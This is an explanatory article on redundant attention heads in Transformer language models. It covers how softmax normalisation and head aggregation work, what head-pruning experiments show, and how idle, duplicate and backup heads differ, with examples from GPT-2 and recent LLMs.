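# Redundant attention heads: how they add noise and how normalisation changes it

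## What attention heads compute and how their outputs are combined

The Transformer is the neural network architecture behind most large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that the network revises layer by layer. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and each head computes its own weighted average of the tokens.

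Researchers can delete many of these heads from a trained model and lose little accuracy. Whether a surplus head is harmless while it remains in the model depends on what it adds to the layer's output. That in turn depends on normalisation, the rule that sets how much total weight a head assigns.

### From scores to weights

When a layer updates one token in a sequence of $L$ tokens, each head uses three learned matrices. The first maps that token to a *query* vector $q$. The second and third map every token $\ell$ in the sequence to a *key* vector $k_\ell$ and a *value* vector $v_\ell$. The head then takes a weighted average of the value vectors, with weights determined by the query and keys.

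The comparison between query and key is a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way:

$$s_\ell = \frac{q \cdot k_\ell}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the score of token $\ell$ and $d_k$ is the number of components in each key vector. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the Transformer. If the components of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so without the division, vectors with more components tend to produce larger scores. Vaswani et al. suspected that large scores leave the next step with extremely small gradients, which would make the head hard to train.

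That next step is the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights:

$$a_\ell = \frac{e^{s_\ell}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{s_j}}, \qquad r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell v_\ell$$

The weights $a_\ell$ are all positive and sum to 1. The head's output $r$ is the average of the value vectors under those weights.

Suppose there are five tokens with scores 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Since $e^6 \approx 403.4$ and $e^0 = 1$, the denominator is about 407.4. The first token's weight is $403.4/407.4 \approx 0.99$ and each of the others has a weight of about 0.0025, so the output is nearly the first token's value vector. If the first token's score were 2 instead of 6, its weight would be only 0.65. The weight also depends on sequence length. If the token with score 6 were among 999 others that score 0, its weight would drop to 0.29.

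### Adding up the heads

A layer with $H$ heads runs this computation $H$ times, with separate matrices for each head. In the original Transformer, token vectors had 512 components and each layer had eight heads, whose queries, keys and values each had 64 components. Eight heads of this size together need about as much computation as one full-width head. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, cites the 96 heads of GPT-3 and argues that having so many makes sense even if each token needs information from only one other token, because spreading many stored relations over many small heads reduces interference between the relations.

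The layer then has to merge the head outputs $r_1, \dots, r_H$ into one vector. In the formulation of Vaswani and colleagues, it lays them end to end and multiplies the long vector by a learned output matrix $W_O$. This makes the heads look more entangled than they are. Cut $W_O$ into $H$ blocks of columns, one block per head. Multiplying the stacked vector by the whole matrix amounts to multiplying each head's piece by its own block and adding the results:

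$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_H \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h r_h$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) show in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that concatenating the heads' outputs and projecting the result is equivalent to summing a separate contribution from each head. They conclude that heads are "independent and additive". Concatenation is used because it runs fast on hardware, but the sum is easier to reason about. The sum also makes it simple to define removing a head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiply each head's term by 0 or 1, and setting one multiplier to 0 deletes exactly that head's contribution.

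The layer sums the heads' outputs, so one head attending strongly to a token does not reduce another head's contribution. If one head attends to the relevant token and another does not, the sum still includes both outputs. The layer adds this sum to the token's existing vector. Only later parts of the network, starting with the feed-forward layer that processes each token separately, can combine the heads' contributions non-linearly.

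A simpler version of the sum has turned out to be useful for theory. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study a *single-location task*: one token in a synthetic sequence carries a signal, the rest are pure noise, and the model has to output the token with the signal. Their model drops the value and output matrices and averages the heads with the same fixed factor:

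$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_{h\ell}\, x_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the vector of token $\ell$ and $a_{h\ell}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives it. This is *uniform aggregation*. It is the special case of the general sum in which every head works at full width, the value vectors are the tokens themselves, and each block $W_O^h$ is the identity matrix divided by $H$. Every head has the same say in the output on every input.

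Training can make the block $W_O^h$ of an unhelpful head small. But the block is fixed after training, so a head that is useful on one sentence in ten has the same block on the other nine. Some designs therefore scale each head's output by a factor that depends on the input. *MoH* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the plain sum with $\sum_h g_h W_O^h r_h$, where a small routing network computes the factor $g_h$ for each token and sets it to zero for the heads it does not select.

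### A head with nothing to find

Softmax has no setting for "none of these". Give all five tokens in the example a score of 0, and each gets a weight of 0.2. Now lower every score to −100, as if to register that no token is of any interest. Each weight is still 0.2. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every score multiplies each term of the fraction, above and below the line, by $e^{-c}$, and the factor cancels:

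$$\frac{e^{s_\ell - c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j - c}} = \frac{e^{s_\ell}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

*Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses this invariance to show that lowering all the scores together cannot reduce the total weight on the tokens, which stays at 1. The scores carry information about which token matters more than which other token. Information about whether any of them matters at all gets lost in the division. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Scaled Attention*, draw the practical consequence, for which they credit a 2023 argument by Miller: a head must distribute its full weight even in a context where no token deserves much of it. So a head with nothing to find still returns an average of some tokens. (Miller's remedy, an extra term in the denominator, is the basis of the variant called softmax-1.)

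A head's attention weights sum to 1, but its output can still be close to zero. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it is small when nearly all the weight is on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Trained models often do this, commonly with the first token of the sequence, and a token that absorbs unneeded weight in this way is called an *attention sink*. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) traces extreme values inside trained models to heads that are learning to leave a token's vector unchanged. Training pushes the softmax inputs of these heads further and further apart to bring the other weights down to zero, which no finite score achieves exactly.

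With uniform aggregation in the single-location task, a head with nothing to contribute cannot keep its output small by attending to a sink. The value vectors are the tokens themselves, which are all noisy, and none has a small enough norm to serve as a sink. Such a head therefore has fewer ways to avoid adding noise in the simplified model than in a full-size network, and this difference matters when comparing the model's theorems with such a network.

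### What "redundant" can mean

Michel and colleagues call a head redundant "given the rest of the model" if the model performs comparably without it. This test measures the effect of removing a head while the rest of the model stays in place, so quite different heads can pass it.

An *idle* head counts as redundant because its output is close to zero on a given input. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of spotting such heads in 14 language models. They set the outputs of the suspected heads to zero, choosing a new set for each input, and measured the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The best indicator for most models was the length of the head's output vector relative to that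 of other heads in its layer. Looking only for heads that put their attention weight on the first token missed many idle heads, as expected if idleness depends on output size.

A *duplicate* head computes nearly the same thing as another head, so the layer keeps the information if one of them is removed. How common duplicates are depends on what is compared. *ProxyAttn* (2025) compares which tokens the heads treat as important. On texts of 128,000 tokens, it found that one proxy head was enough to estimate this for all 32 heads of a Llama model, while a Qwen model needed about four. *HydraHead* (2026) compares the heads' outputs. In most of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, it found at least one pair of heads whose outputs are nearly at right angles, and it concludes that heads within a layer are not redundant copies. The two findings are compatible because heads can attend to the same tokens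 and extract different information from them. However, the conclusion in *HydraHead* is a little stronger than this measurement supports, because each layer's 16 heads form 120 pairs, and many of the others could be duplicates even if one pair is dissimilar.

A *backup* head takes over a function only after the head that normally performs it is removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the standard example in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands somebody a drink, cut off just before the recipient's name. Certain heads copy the name Mary to the output. Knocking out those heads caused other heads, which had not been copying the name, to start copying it. Removing only the backup head, or only the head it backs up, would therefore have little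 effect on the output.

### Specialised and misdirected heads

Two more labels describe a head's relation to the data, whereas the earlier ones describe what it adds to the rest of the model. A *specialised* head is aligned with some feature of the data in a way that other heads are not, so it gives high scores to tokens that carry the feature. A head is *misdirected* on a given input if it puts its weight on irrelevant tokens.

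The same head can be both, depending on the input. One of the synthetic data sets of Sagitova and colleagues contains a feature whose sign flips at random from one sequence to the next. When the sign is positive, a head aligned with the positive version might produce the scores 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 from the earlier example and pick out the right token. When the sign is negative, the scores become −6, 0, 0, 0, 0. The relevant token now gets a weight of 0.0006 and each irrelevant one about 0.25, so the head returns the average of the four irrelevant tokens, at full weight. The head is as specialised as before, but its specialism is of no use on this input, and the same may be true of most inputs for a head tuned to one feature among many.

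### Where normalisation acts

"Normalisation" refers to operations at three places in an attention layer. Within a head, softmax makes the weights over the tokens sum to 1, and variants of it let the total fall below 1. Across heads, a further normalisation can make the heads compete for influence. *Softmax Linear Attention* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a softmax over the heads, and the Bayes-softmax of Sagitova and colleagues runs over all pairs of head and token at once. On the layer's output, *layer normalisation* rescales the summed vector to a standard size. The original Transformer does this after the layer has added its input back in, while the recent Peri-LN arrangement, named in *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), does it before. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the original placement has gone out of use, many models normalise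 only the input to each layer, and OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use the Peri-LN arrangement.

These choices determine when a head that contributes nothing useful harms the output. In the single-location task with standard softmax, Sagitova and colleagues find that redundant heads add a persistent error to the output. They note that redundant components become harmless in the limit in another solvable model, where attention learns linear regression from examples in its input. Adler suggests that repeating an important relation across several heads can reduce noise.

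## What happens when heads are removed from trained models

Researchers remove head $h$ from a trained model by changing its multiplier in the layer's sum, the *mask* $\xi_h$, from 1 to 0. The change in the loss (the error that training minimises) or in a test score measures how much the model relied on that head. Some researchers then train the model further and others do not, and this choice affects the result a good deal.

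### Scoring heads by importance

Testing heads one at a time takes one evaluation per head, which is slow but feasible. Testing every combination is out of the question, since there are more than $10^{23}$ ways to pick ten heads from a thousand. Michel and colleagues therefore rank heads by a cheaper score. They treat the mask as a continuous number and ask how strongly the loss responds to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

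Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on input $x$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. By the chain rule, the derivative is the dot product of the head's contribution with the gradient of the loss with respect to that contribution, so one forward and one backward pass give the derivatives for all heads. To a first approximation, removing head $h$ changes the loss on $x$ by $-\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \xi_h$, so a positive derivative means that reducing the head's contribution would lower the loss on this input.

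Suppose the derivative is +0.4 on one sentence and −0.4 on another. The plain average is 0, so the head would look irrelevant even though it affects both sentences. The average of the absolute values is 0.4. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for this reason. But it also means that $I_h$ measures sensitivity without regard to direction. A head that raises the loss on most inputs gets a high score, just like a head that lowers it, so pruning the lowest scores first removes heads with little effect and can easily miss harmful ones.

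### Translation models and BERT

In 2019, Michel and colleagues applied both methods to two models. The first translated English into French, using an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to produce the translation. It scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The second was BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

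The translation model's encoder has 96 self-attention heads. Removing them one at a time changed BLEU significantly (p < 0.01) in only eight cases, and BLEU rose in four of them. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 96 tests, so most of the eight effects are probably real, but they are small, ranging from a loss of 0.53 BLEU to a gain of 0.24.

Of the 96 removals, 71 raised BLEU at least slightly, including changes that were not significant. This is weak evidence that surplus heads do harm, because the average change was only +0.03 and all 96 differences share one baseline. If the intact model happened to score a little below its usual level on this test set, nearly every removal would look like a small improvement.

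Michel and colleagues then removed multiple heads together from across the whole network, lowest $I_h$ first, without retraining. Removing about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's did no noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. The limit varied with the task, and a BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews could lose up to 60% of its heads.

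They also cut one layer at a time down to a single head. No BERT layer lost a significant amount of accuracy. Most layers of the translation model still worked well, but the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, through which the decoder gets information about the source sentence, lost 13.56 BLEU even with the head that did best on the test data. When the head was chosen on a separate data set, the loss was 18.89 BLEU.

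Some heads become dispensable only as training proceeds. In a smaller German-to-English model with 6 layers of 8 heads, Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning at every epoch (one pass through the training data). In epochs 1 and 2, BLEU fell in proportion to the share of heads removed, so all heads mattered about equally. From epoch 10 onwards, the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU with up to 40% of its heads removed. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. After about 1,000 training steps, removing heads that help with ambiguous words begins to hurt these models more than removing comparison heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, one of the heads that help with ambiguous words mattered more early in training and another mattered more later.

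### Pruning with learned gates

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to keep. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$, which works like a mask except that the model learns its value. They wanted a penalty on the number of open gates, but a count has no useful gradient. So they made each gate a random variable with some probability of being exactly 0, and minimised

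$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h} \bigl(1 - P(g_h = 0)\bigr)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. The gates ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, which leaves an ordinary Transformer with fewer heads. The gates do not depend on the input, so a closed gate removes its head for every sentence.

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained English-to-Russian model, froze the decoder, and continued training the encoder with a gate on each attention head. On the standard WMT translation data, closing the gates on 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film and television subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, closing 44 of the 48 lowered it by 0.25.

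Before pruning, they had identified three types among the heads that contributed most to the output:

- *Positional* heads give their largest weight to the token directly before or after the current one at least 90% of the time.
- *Syntactic* heads link words in a grammatical relation. In the subtitles model, the best head for getting from an object to its verb was right 84% of the time, against 46% for always guessing the most common distance between the two.
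- One head in the first layer picks out rare words. In the subtitles model it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences that contained an uncommon word.

Heads with clear positional and syntactic roles were removed last. With only 17 heads left in the subtitles model, every type of head was still present. As the number shrank further, some roles moved to other heads, and positional heads began to track syntactic relations as well.

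In the well-known case where 38 of 48 heads were removed, the remaining 10 could do the work of all 48 after some further training. But those 10 could have taken over the removed heads' functions during that training, so the result does not show that the removed heads had been doing nothing.

The surplus heads also seem to help while the model is learning. When Voita and colleagues applied gates to the decoder too, their smallest WMT model kept 26 heads out of 144 and scored 28.90 BLEU, against 29.6 for the full model. A model with the same 26 heads, trained from random weights, reached only 28.41. Voita and colleagues suggest that heads are less likely to learn important roles if the model starts with few of them.

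### Large language models

Recent studies remove heads from much larger models and test them on harder tasks. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, removed the queries and keys from the top layers of four models, so tokens in those layers no longer gather information from other tokens. Each head passes on the token's own value vector, and a scaling factor between 0 and 1, chosen for each layer, reduces the result. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, instead set the output of a head to zero if it was among those that put the most weight on the first token.

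Neither group retrained its models. The table shows average accuracy on multiple-choice tests (six in one study and eight in the other) and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems for which the model writes out a solution.

| Study | Model | Heads removed | Multiple choice, before → after (%) | GSM8K, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Liu | Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 65.6 → 64.0 | 49.7 → 36.2 |
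| Liu and Liu | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 25% | 65.7 → 64.6 | 36.5 → 23.9 |
| Liu and Liu | Qwen2-7B | 14% | 67.6 → 66.8 | 78.3 → 62.2 |
| Liu and Liu | Gemma2-9B | 14% | 69.1 → 69.0 | 68.3 → 30.0 |
| Sok and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5% | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 |
| Sok and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 |
| Sok and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

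The multiple-choice average fell by less than two points in every case, while GSM8K fell by 5 to 54 points. The older methods that both groups compared theirs with did even worse on GSM8K. One of these, Wanda-sp, removes heads whose weights and inputs are small. When Liu and Liu used it to remove 14% of the heads of Gemma2-9B, the GSM8K score fell from 68.3 to zero. The multiple-choice average rose slightly, from 69.1 to 69.5, so those heads would have counted as redundant on the multiple-choice tests alone.

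Liu and Liu attribute the gap to the length of the answers. A GSM8K solution often runs to 256 tokens, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. On TriviaQA, where answers take about 16 tokens, the pruned Llama model dropped from 70.6 to 61.5, a smaller relative loss than on GSM8K. But length can't be the whole explanation. On HumanEval, which asks for short programs, Sok and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B barely changed (34.8 to 34.1), although it lost a third of its GSM8K score. The loss also varies a lot between models. With the same share of heads removed, Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its GSM8K score and Qwen3-4B kept 37%.

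Removing a single head from these models can greatly reduce performance. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) describes removing the 32 heads of one late layer of Qwen3-8B one at a time. Most removals lowered GSM8K accuracy little or not at all, but a few lowered it by about 60 percentage points. No single head in the 2019 translation encoder had an effect nearly that large.

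The effect of removing heads also depends on where they are in the network. Liu and Liu removed eight layers' worth of heads from Llama-3.1-8B without adjusting the scale of the output. The model's multiple-choice average was 60.4 when the heads came from the top of the network and 32.7 when they came from the bottom. Liu and Liu attribute this to token vectors becoming more alike in higher layers, so that attention there has less to distinguish and is closer to a plain average.

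All this means the importance score has to be chosen carefully. Many pruning methods are evaluated by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text (lower is better), but Sok and colleagues found that it can rank methods wrongly. When a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's heads were removed, Wanda-sp had a better perplexity than their own method (10.8 against 20.6) but a lower score on the multiple-choice tests (57.2% against 63.1%).

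One remedy is to measure importance directly on reasoning problems. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) mask each head in turn on a small set of these problems and record how much performance drops. They use these scores to decide which individual weights to prune. With 10–20% of weights removed, their method beat the original Wanda method, which also prunes individual weights, in most of their comparisons.

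Even a score based on reasoning can fail. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) examines scores based on the token that states the final answer. This signal saturates in every tested model that writes out its reasoning, presumably because the answer is nearly certain once the reasoning is written. Pruning by these scores destroyed reasoning accuracy but hardly changed perplexity.

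### When removal helps

A model sometimes does better without certain heads. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025) removed single heads from four models and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. Many removals did no harm, although removing one head in the first layer took accuracy almost to zero in three of the models. Removing another head improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 16% on counting and probability. Nguyen et al. suggest that heads whose removal helps add redundant or noisy signals.

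Selection surely explains part of this. The 500 problems cover seven subjects, about 71 problems each, and when many heads are tested on so few problems, the best one will look good by luck. The results for one layer of the same model also suggest that chance plays a part. Removing its 12 heads one by one raised the geometry score in 11 cases and lowered the precalculus score in 9. The intact model probably scored a little below its usual level on these geometry problems and a little above it on precalculus, since it is unlikely that nearly every head in the layer harms geometry while most help with precalculus. The 71 small gains in the translation model have the same problem, because they are also measured against a shared baseline.

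Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) provide better evidence in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* They chose which heads to remove using one set of examples and tested the choice on another. They used three models of about three billion parameters, each with 576 or 672 heads. For each task, they removed each head individually, took the ten most promising, tested all combinations of up to three of those, and kept the best.

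Accuracy on fresh examples rose in all 12 pairs of model and task. The median gain was 2.1 points, and the largest was 13.1, on arithmetic in SmolLM3. Some of the smaller gains could be luck. On the programming test MBPP, two of the three models wrote only eight or nine more correct programs out of 500. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gains of 1.3 to 2.1 points on the commonsense test HellaSwag, which were measured on more than 10,000 questions.

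A head that is bad for a given task isn't necessarily noisy. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter also analyse a small attention model with three heads in which such heads arise without any noise in the data. Two tasks share an input feature, whose correct coefficient is 0 in task A and $a$ in task B. The model cannot distinguish inputs from the two tasks, so training settles on $a/2$, which leaves a squared error of $a^2/4$ on both.

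They prove that gradient descent from small random weights gathers the shared feature into one of the three heads. With probability 4/9, that head carries neither of the other two features. In that case, removing the head reduces the error on task A to zero but raises the error on task B to $a^2$. They do not claim that this mechanism explains the gains in the language models.

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing a small number of heads with extreme importance scores raised accuracy on code completion, and attributes the gain to competition between circuits. But in a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy collapsed after about 200 removals on one task and about 400 on another. Removing heads at random led to a more gradual decline.

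### What removal shows about noise

Removing heads from full-size models seldom helps. Every pruned model in the table lost accuracy on both measures, and the clear gains came from searching hundreds of heads for up to three that hurt performance on one task. If redundant heads did much harm, removing them should help more often, as one would expect from the single-location task, where Sagitova and colleagues find that redundant heads add a persistent error.

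Removing a single head is a weak test. If a layer has 16 heads and ten of them add a little noise, deleting one leaves most of the noise in place, and the improvement may be too small to measure. Removing many noisy heads together should help more, because the benefits would add up. But when Michel and colleagues removed 20% or 40% of heads together, the best result they reported was no noticeable harm. This is only moderately strong evidence, since pruning by $I_h$ tends to remove heads with little influence in either direction.

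Another objection is that the rest of the network has adapted to each head's output. MT Weekly's *Analyzing Self Attention* (2019), a blog post on the gate experiments, argues that without fine-tuning, removing even a head that produces only noise would break the model, because the other parts are tuned to that particular noise. This prediction is too strong, because Michel and colleagues had removed heads one at a time, and most removals did not break the model. It is plausible, though, that the damage from removal hides some of the benefit. If so, the benefit should appear once the model has readjusted. Voita and colleagues let their models readjust, and the best pruned model on the WMT data scored 29.62 BLEU, against 29.6 for the full model.

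One result does show that unhelpful attention output can be very harmful. In Liu and Liu's pruned layers, heads can only return a token's own value vector. When these layers added that output at full strength, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.3% on GSM8K and 12.4% on TriviaQA. With the scaling factors set to 0.2 or less in seven of the eight layers, the scores were 36.2% and 61.5%. However, the pruning itself created this output, and the later layers were not trained on anything like it, whereas an intact model's heads could become harmless during training.

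A head can also harm performance on particular inputs even if removing it barely changes the average. For example, a specialised head might help a lot on one sentence in ten but be misdirected on the other nine, doing a little damage on each. Removing it permanently would remove both the help and the damage, so the average might hardly change. The effect of removal can be even harder to interpret if a backup head takes over or if the head's output is replaced with zero.

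Detecting such harm requires removing heads on some inputs and keeping them on others. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set of heads for each input, but their best criterion selected heads with small outputs, which could not have added much noise. Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen came closer to the required test by training a system to pick, for each maths question, a head whose removal is likely to lead to a correct answer. On MATH500 and GSM8K, this method beat both random choices of head and repeated sampling from the intact model at nearly every number of attempts, with the largest advantage at one to four attempts. The system learns only which removals go with correct answers, so the gain could come from suppressing misdirected heads or from resolving conflicts of the kind that Nguyen, Bair and Kolter describe.

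## Why a removable head may still be doing work

The pruning experiments show that a model can do without certain heads on certain tests. This has at least four possible explanations. A head may be idle on the test inputs, duplicate another head, have a backup that takes over once it is gone, or matter only on inputs that the test set lacks. Removing the head hurts performance only slightly in all four cases, so telling them apart requires other measurements.

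| Why removal costs little | Head's output on the test inputs | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| It is idle | Close to zero | The output stays close to zero on other kinds of text, and removing further heads doesn't make this one matter |
| It duplicates another head | Substantial | The other head already writes nearly the same thing in the intact model, and removing both does far more damage than the two separate losses added up |
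| A backup takes over | Substantial | Another head's contribution grows after the removal |
| The test lacks the right inputs | Usually close to zero | Both the output and the loss on removal rise on other data |

### Two heads, either of which can go

Suppose heads A and B write signals $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ in favour of the correct answer, and a later layer caps their total at 1, so the final signal is $y = \min(1, a + b)$. Removing either head alone leaves $y$ at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. An accuracy score has much the same effect as the cap, because an answer counts as correct whether its margin over the alternatives is narrow or wide.

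If B is instead in a later layer and writes $b = 1 - a$, it writes 0 as long as A works. The final signal is $y = a + b$. Removing A, B or both gives 1, 1 and 0, as before, so even joint removal can't distinguish a duplicate from a backup in this example. B's output in the intact model does distinguish them, since it is 1 for a duplicate and 0 for a backup.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure this kind of dependence by comparing the joint effect with the separate ones. If $\Delta$ is the change in output caused by a removal, the interaction between two heads is

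$$I_{AB} = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

It equals $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ in both versions of the example, and 0 for heads whose effects simply add up.

The gradient score that Michel and colleagues used for pruning fails here too. Shrinking either head slightly leaves $y$ at 1, so both heads score zero, and a method that removes the lowest-scoring heads first may well delete both. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a fully dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone, so no score built from those three quantities can tell them apart.

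### Idle heads, and heads that the test never needs

The table shows the largest share of heads in each model that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could treat as idle and zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. In the first column, they chose heads by attention weight on the first token. In the second, they used whichever of the eleven other indicators worked best for that model, usually relative output size.

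| Model | By first-token weight (%) | By best other indicator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 1.7 | 19.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.1 | 20.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.6 | 7.5 |
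| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| Mean | 4.6 | 12.2 |

Some of the heads counted as idle still produce substantial output. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, selecting the 15% of heads with the smallest relative outputs on MMLU required a cut-off at 46% of the layer's average. The number of heads counted as idle also depends on how well a model tolerates their removal. In OLMo-2-7B, the share rose from 8.3% to 19.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning, yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changed how the heads' scores were distributed.

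Selecting heads by attention weight gives less stable results across tests. When the same researchers picked 15% of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct's heads by first-token weight, the selection included more than 60% of the heads in layer 23 on MMLU, and over half of those in layer 3 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Selection by output size gave similar shares per layer on both tests. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measures attention weight excluding what goes to attention sinks. A third of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B carry half of the remaining weight. By this measure, activity is uneven but fairly widespread, although the text came from only four novels.

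A count of removable heads applies only to the text used to measure it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) shows this with a very small model that has one attention head and one feed-forward layer. The model predicts the next character in synthetic text with a 64-character alphabet. Three of the characters are triggers, and the character after a trigger has to repeat the one before the trigger, which takes attention. After any other character, the next one depends only on the current one, and the feed-forward layer can handle that alone. Zeroing the head made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but did not affect other predictions. The head would therefore have looked useless on a test set without triggers.

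The same thing happens in a full-size model. One head of Llama-2-7B is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on computer code from GitHub, and zeroing it hurts performance only on the code. Someone who used encyclopedia text to decide which heads to prune would delete it.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

In the Mary and John example, Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's preference for the right name as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores the model turns into probabilities. Three heads, the *name movers*, do most of the copying. Knocking out all three lowered the difference by only 5%.

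Wang and colleagues then picked out the eight heads with the most direct influence on the output after the knockout, and called them backups. In the intact model, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the wrong name. A backup is therefore hard to distinguish from a weak duplicate in practice.

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the difference from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. The backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers were removed. To check that this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backups' outputs at their original values, and the difference fell by a further 0.57.

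They also tested whether a ranking could identify the eight backups among 141 candidate heads. They scored each ranking by the probability that it places a random backup above a random other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.60, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Ranking them by how much their effect grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.94, but this method requires knowing which heads to remove first.

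*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) finds candidates another way, by inferring a head's operation from its weight matrices without running the model on any text. It correctly labelled all three name movers in GPT-2 small as name-copying heads, and it found 31 previously unknown name-copying heads in GPT-2 medium. Many heads can evidently perform the same operation, but the weights alone don't show which are active on a given sentence.

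Backup heads account for only part of the compensation. GPT-2 small also has heads that suppress a name when earlier layers already predict it. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so these heads suppress the name less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two such heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that no component switches on. They weakened a component's signal in steps, from its normal value through zero to its reverse, and measured how much a downstream component then contributed to the answer. If the downstream component switched on, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. On a true-or-false task in four language models, the contribution instead changed roughly in a straight line for 68 of the 81 downstream components they examined. The same was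 true of seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name circuit, and all seven contributed more as the signal weakened.

This is good evidence that compensation is gradual, but weaker evidence that the backups were opposing the answer beforehand. A straight line can start below zero, as it does for a head that pushes against the name, or at or above zero, as it does for a head that already helps a little. The starting contribution of 0.57 that Gong and colleagues measured suggests that the backups, taken together, were already helping. The distinction matters little for pruning, because the loss on removal understates the removed head's contribution in both cases.

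### How much later layers restore

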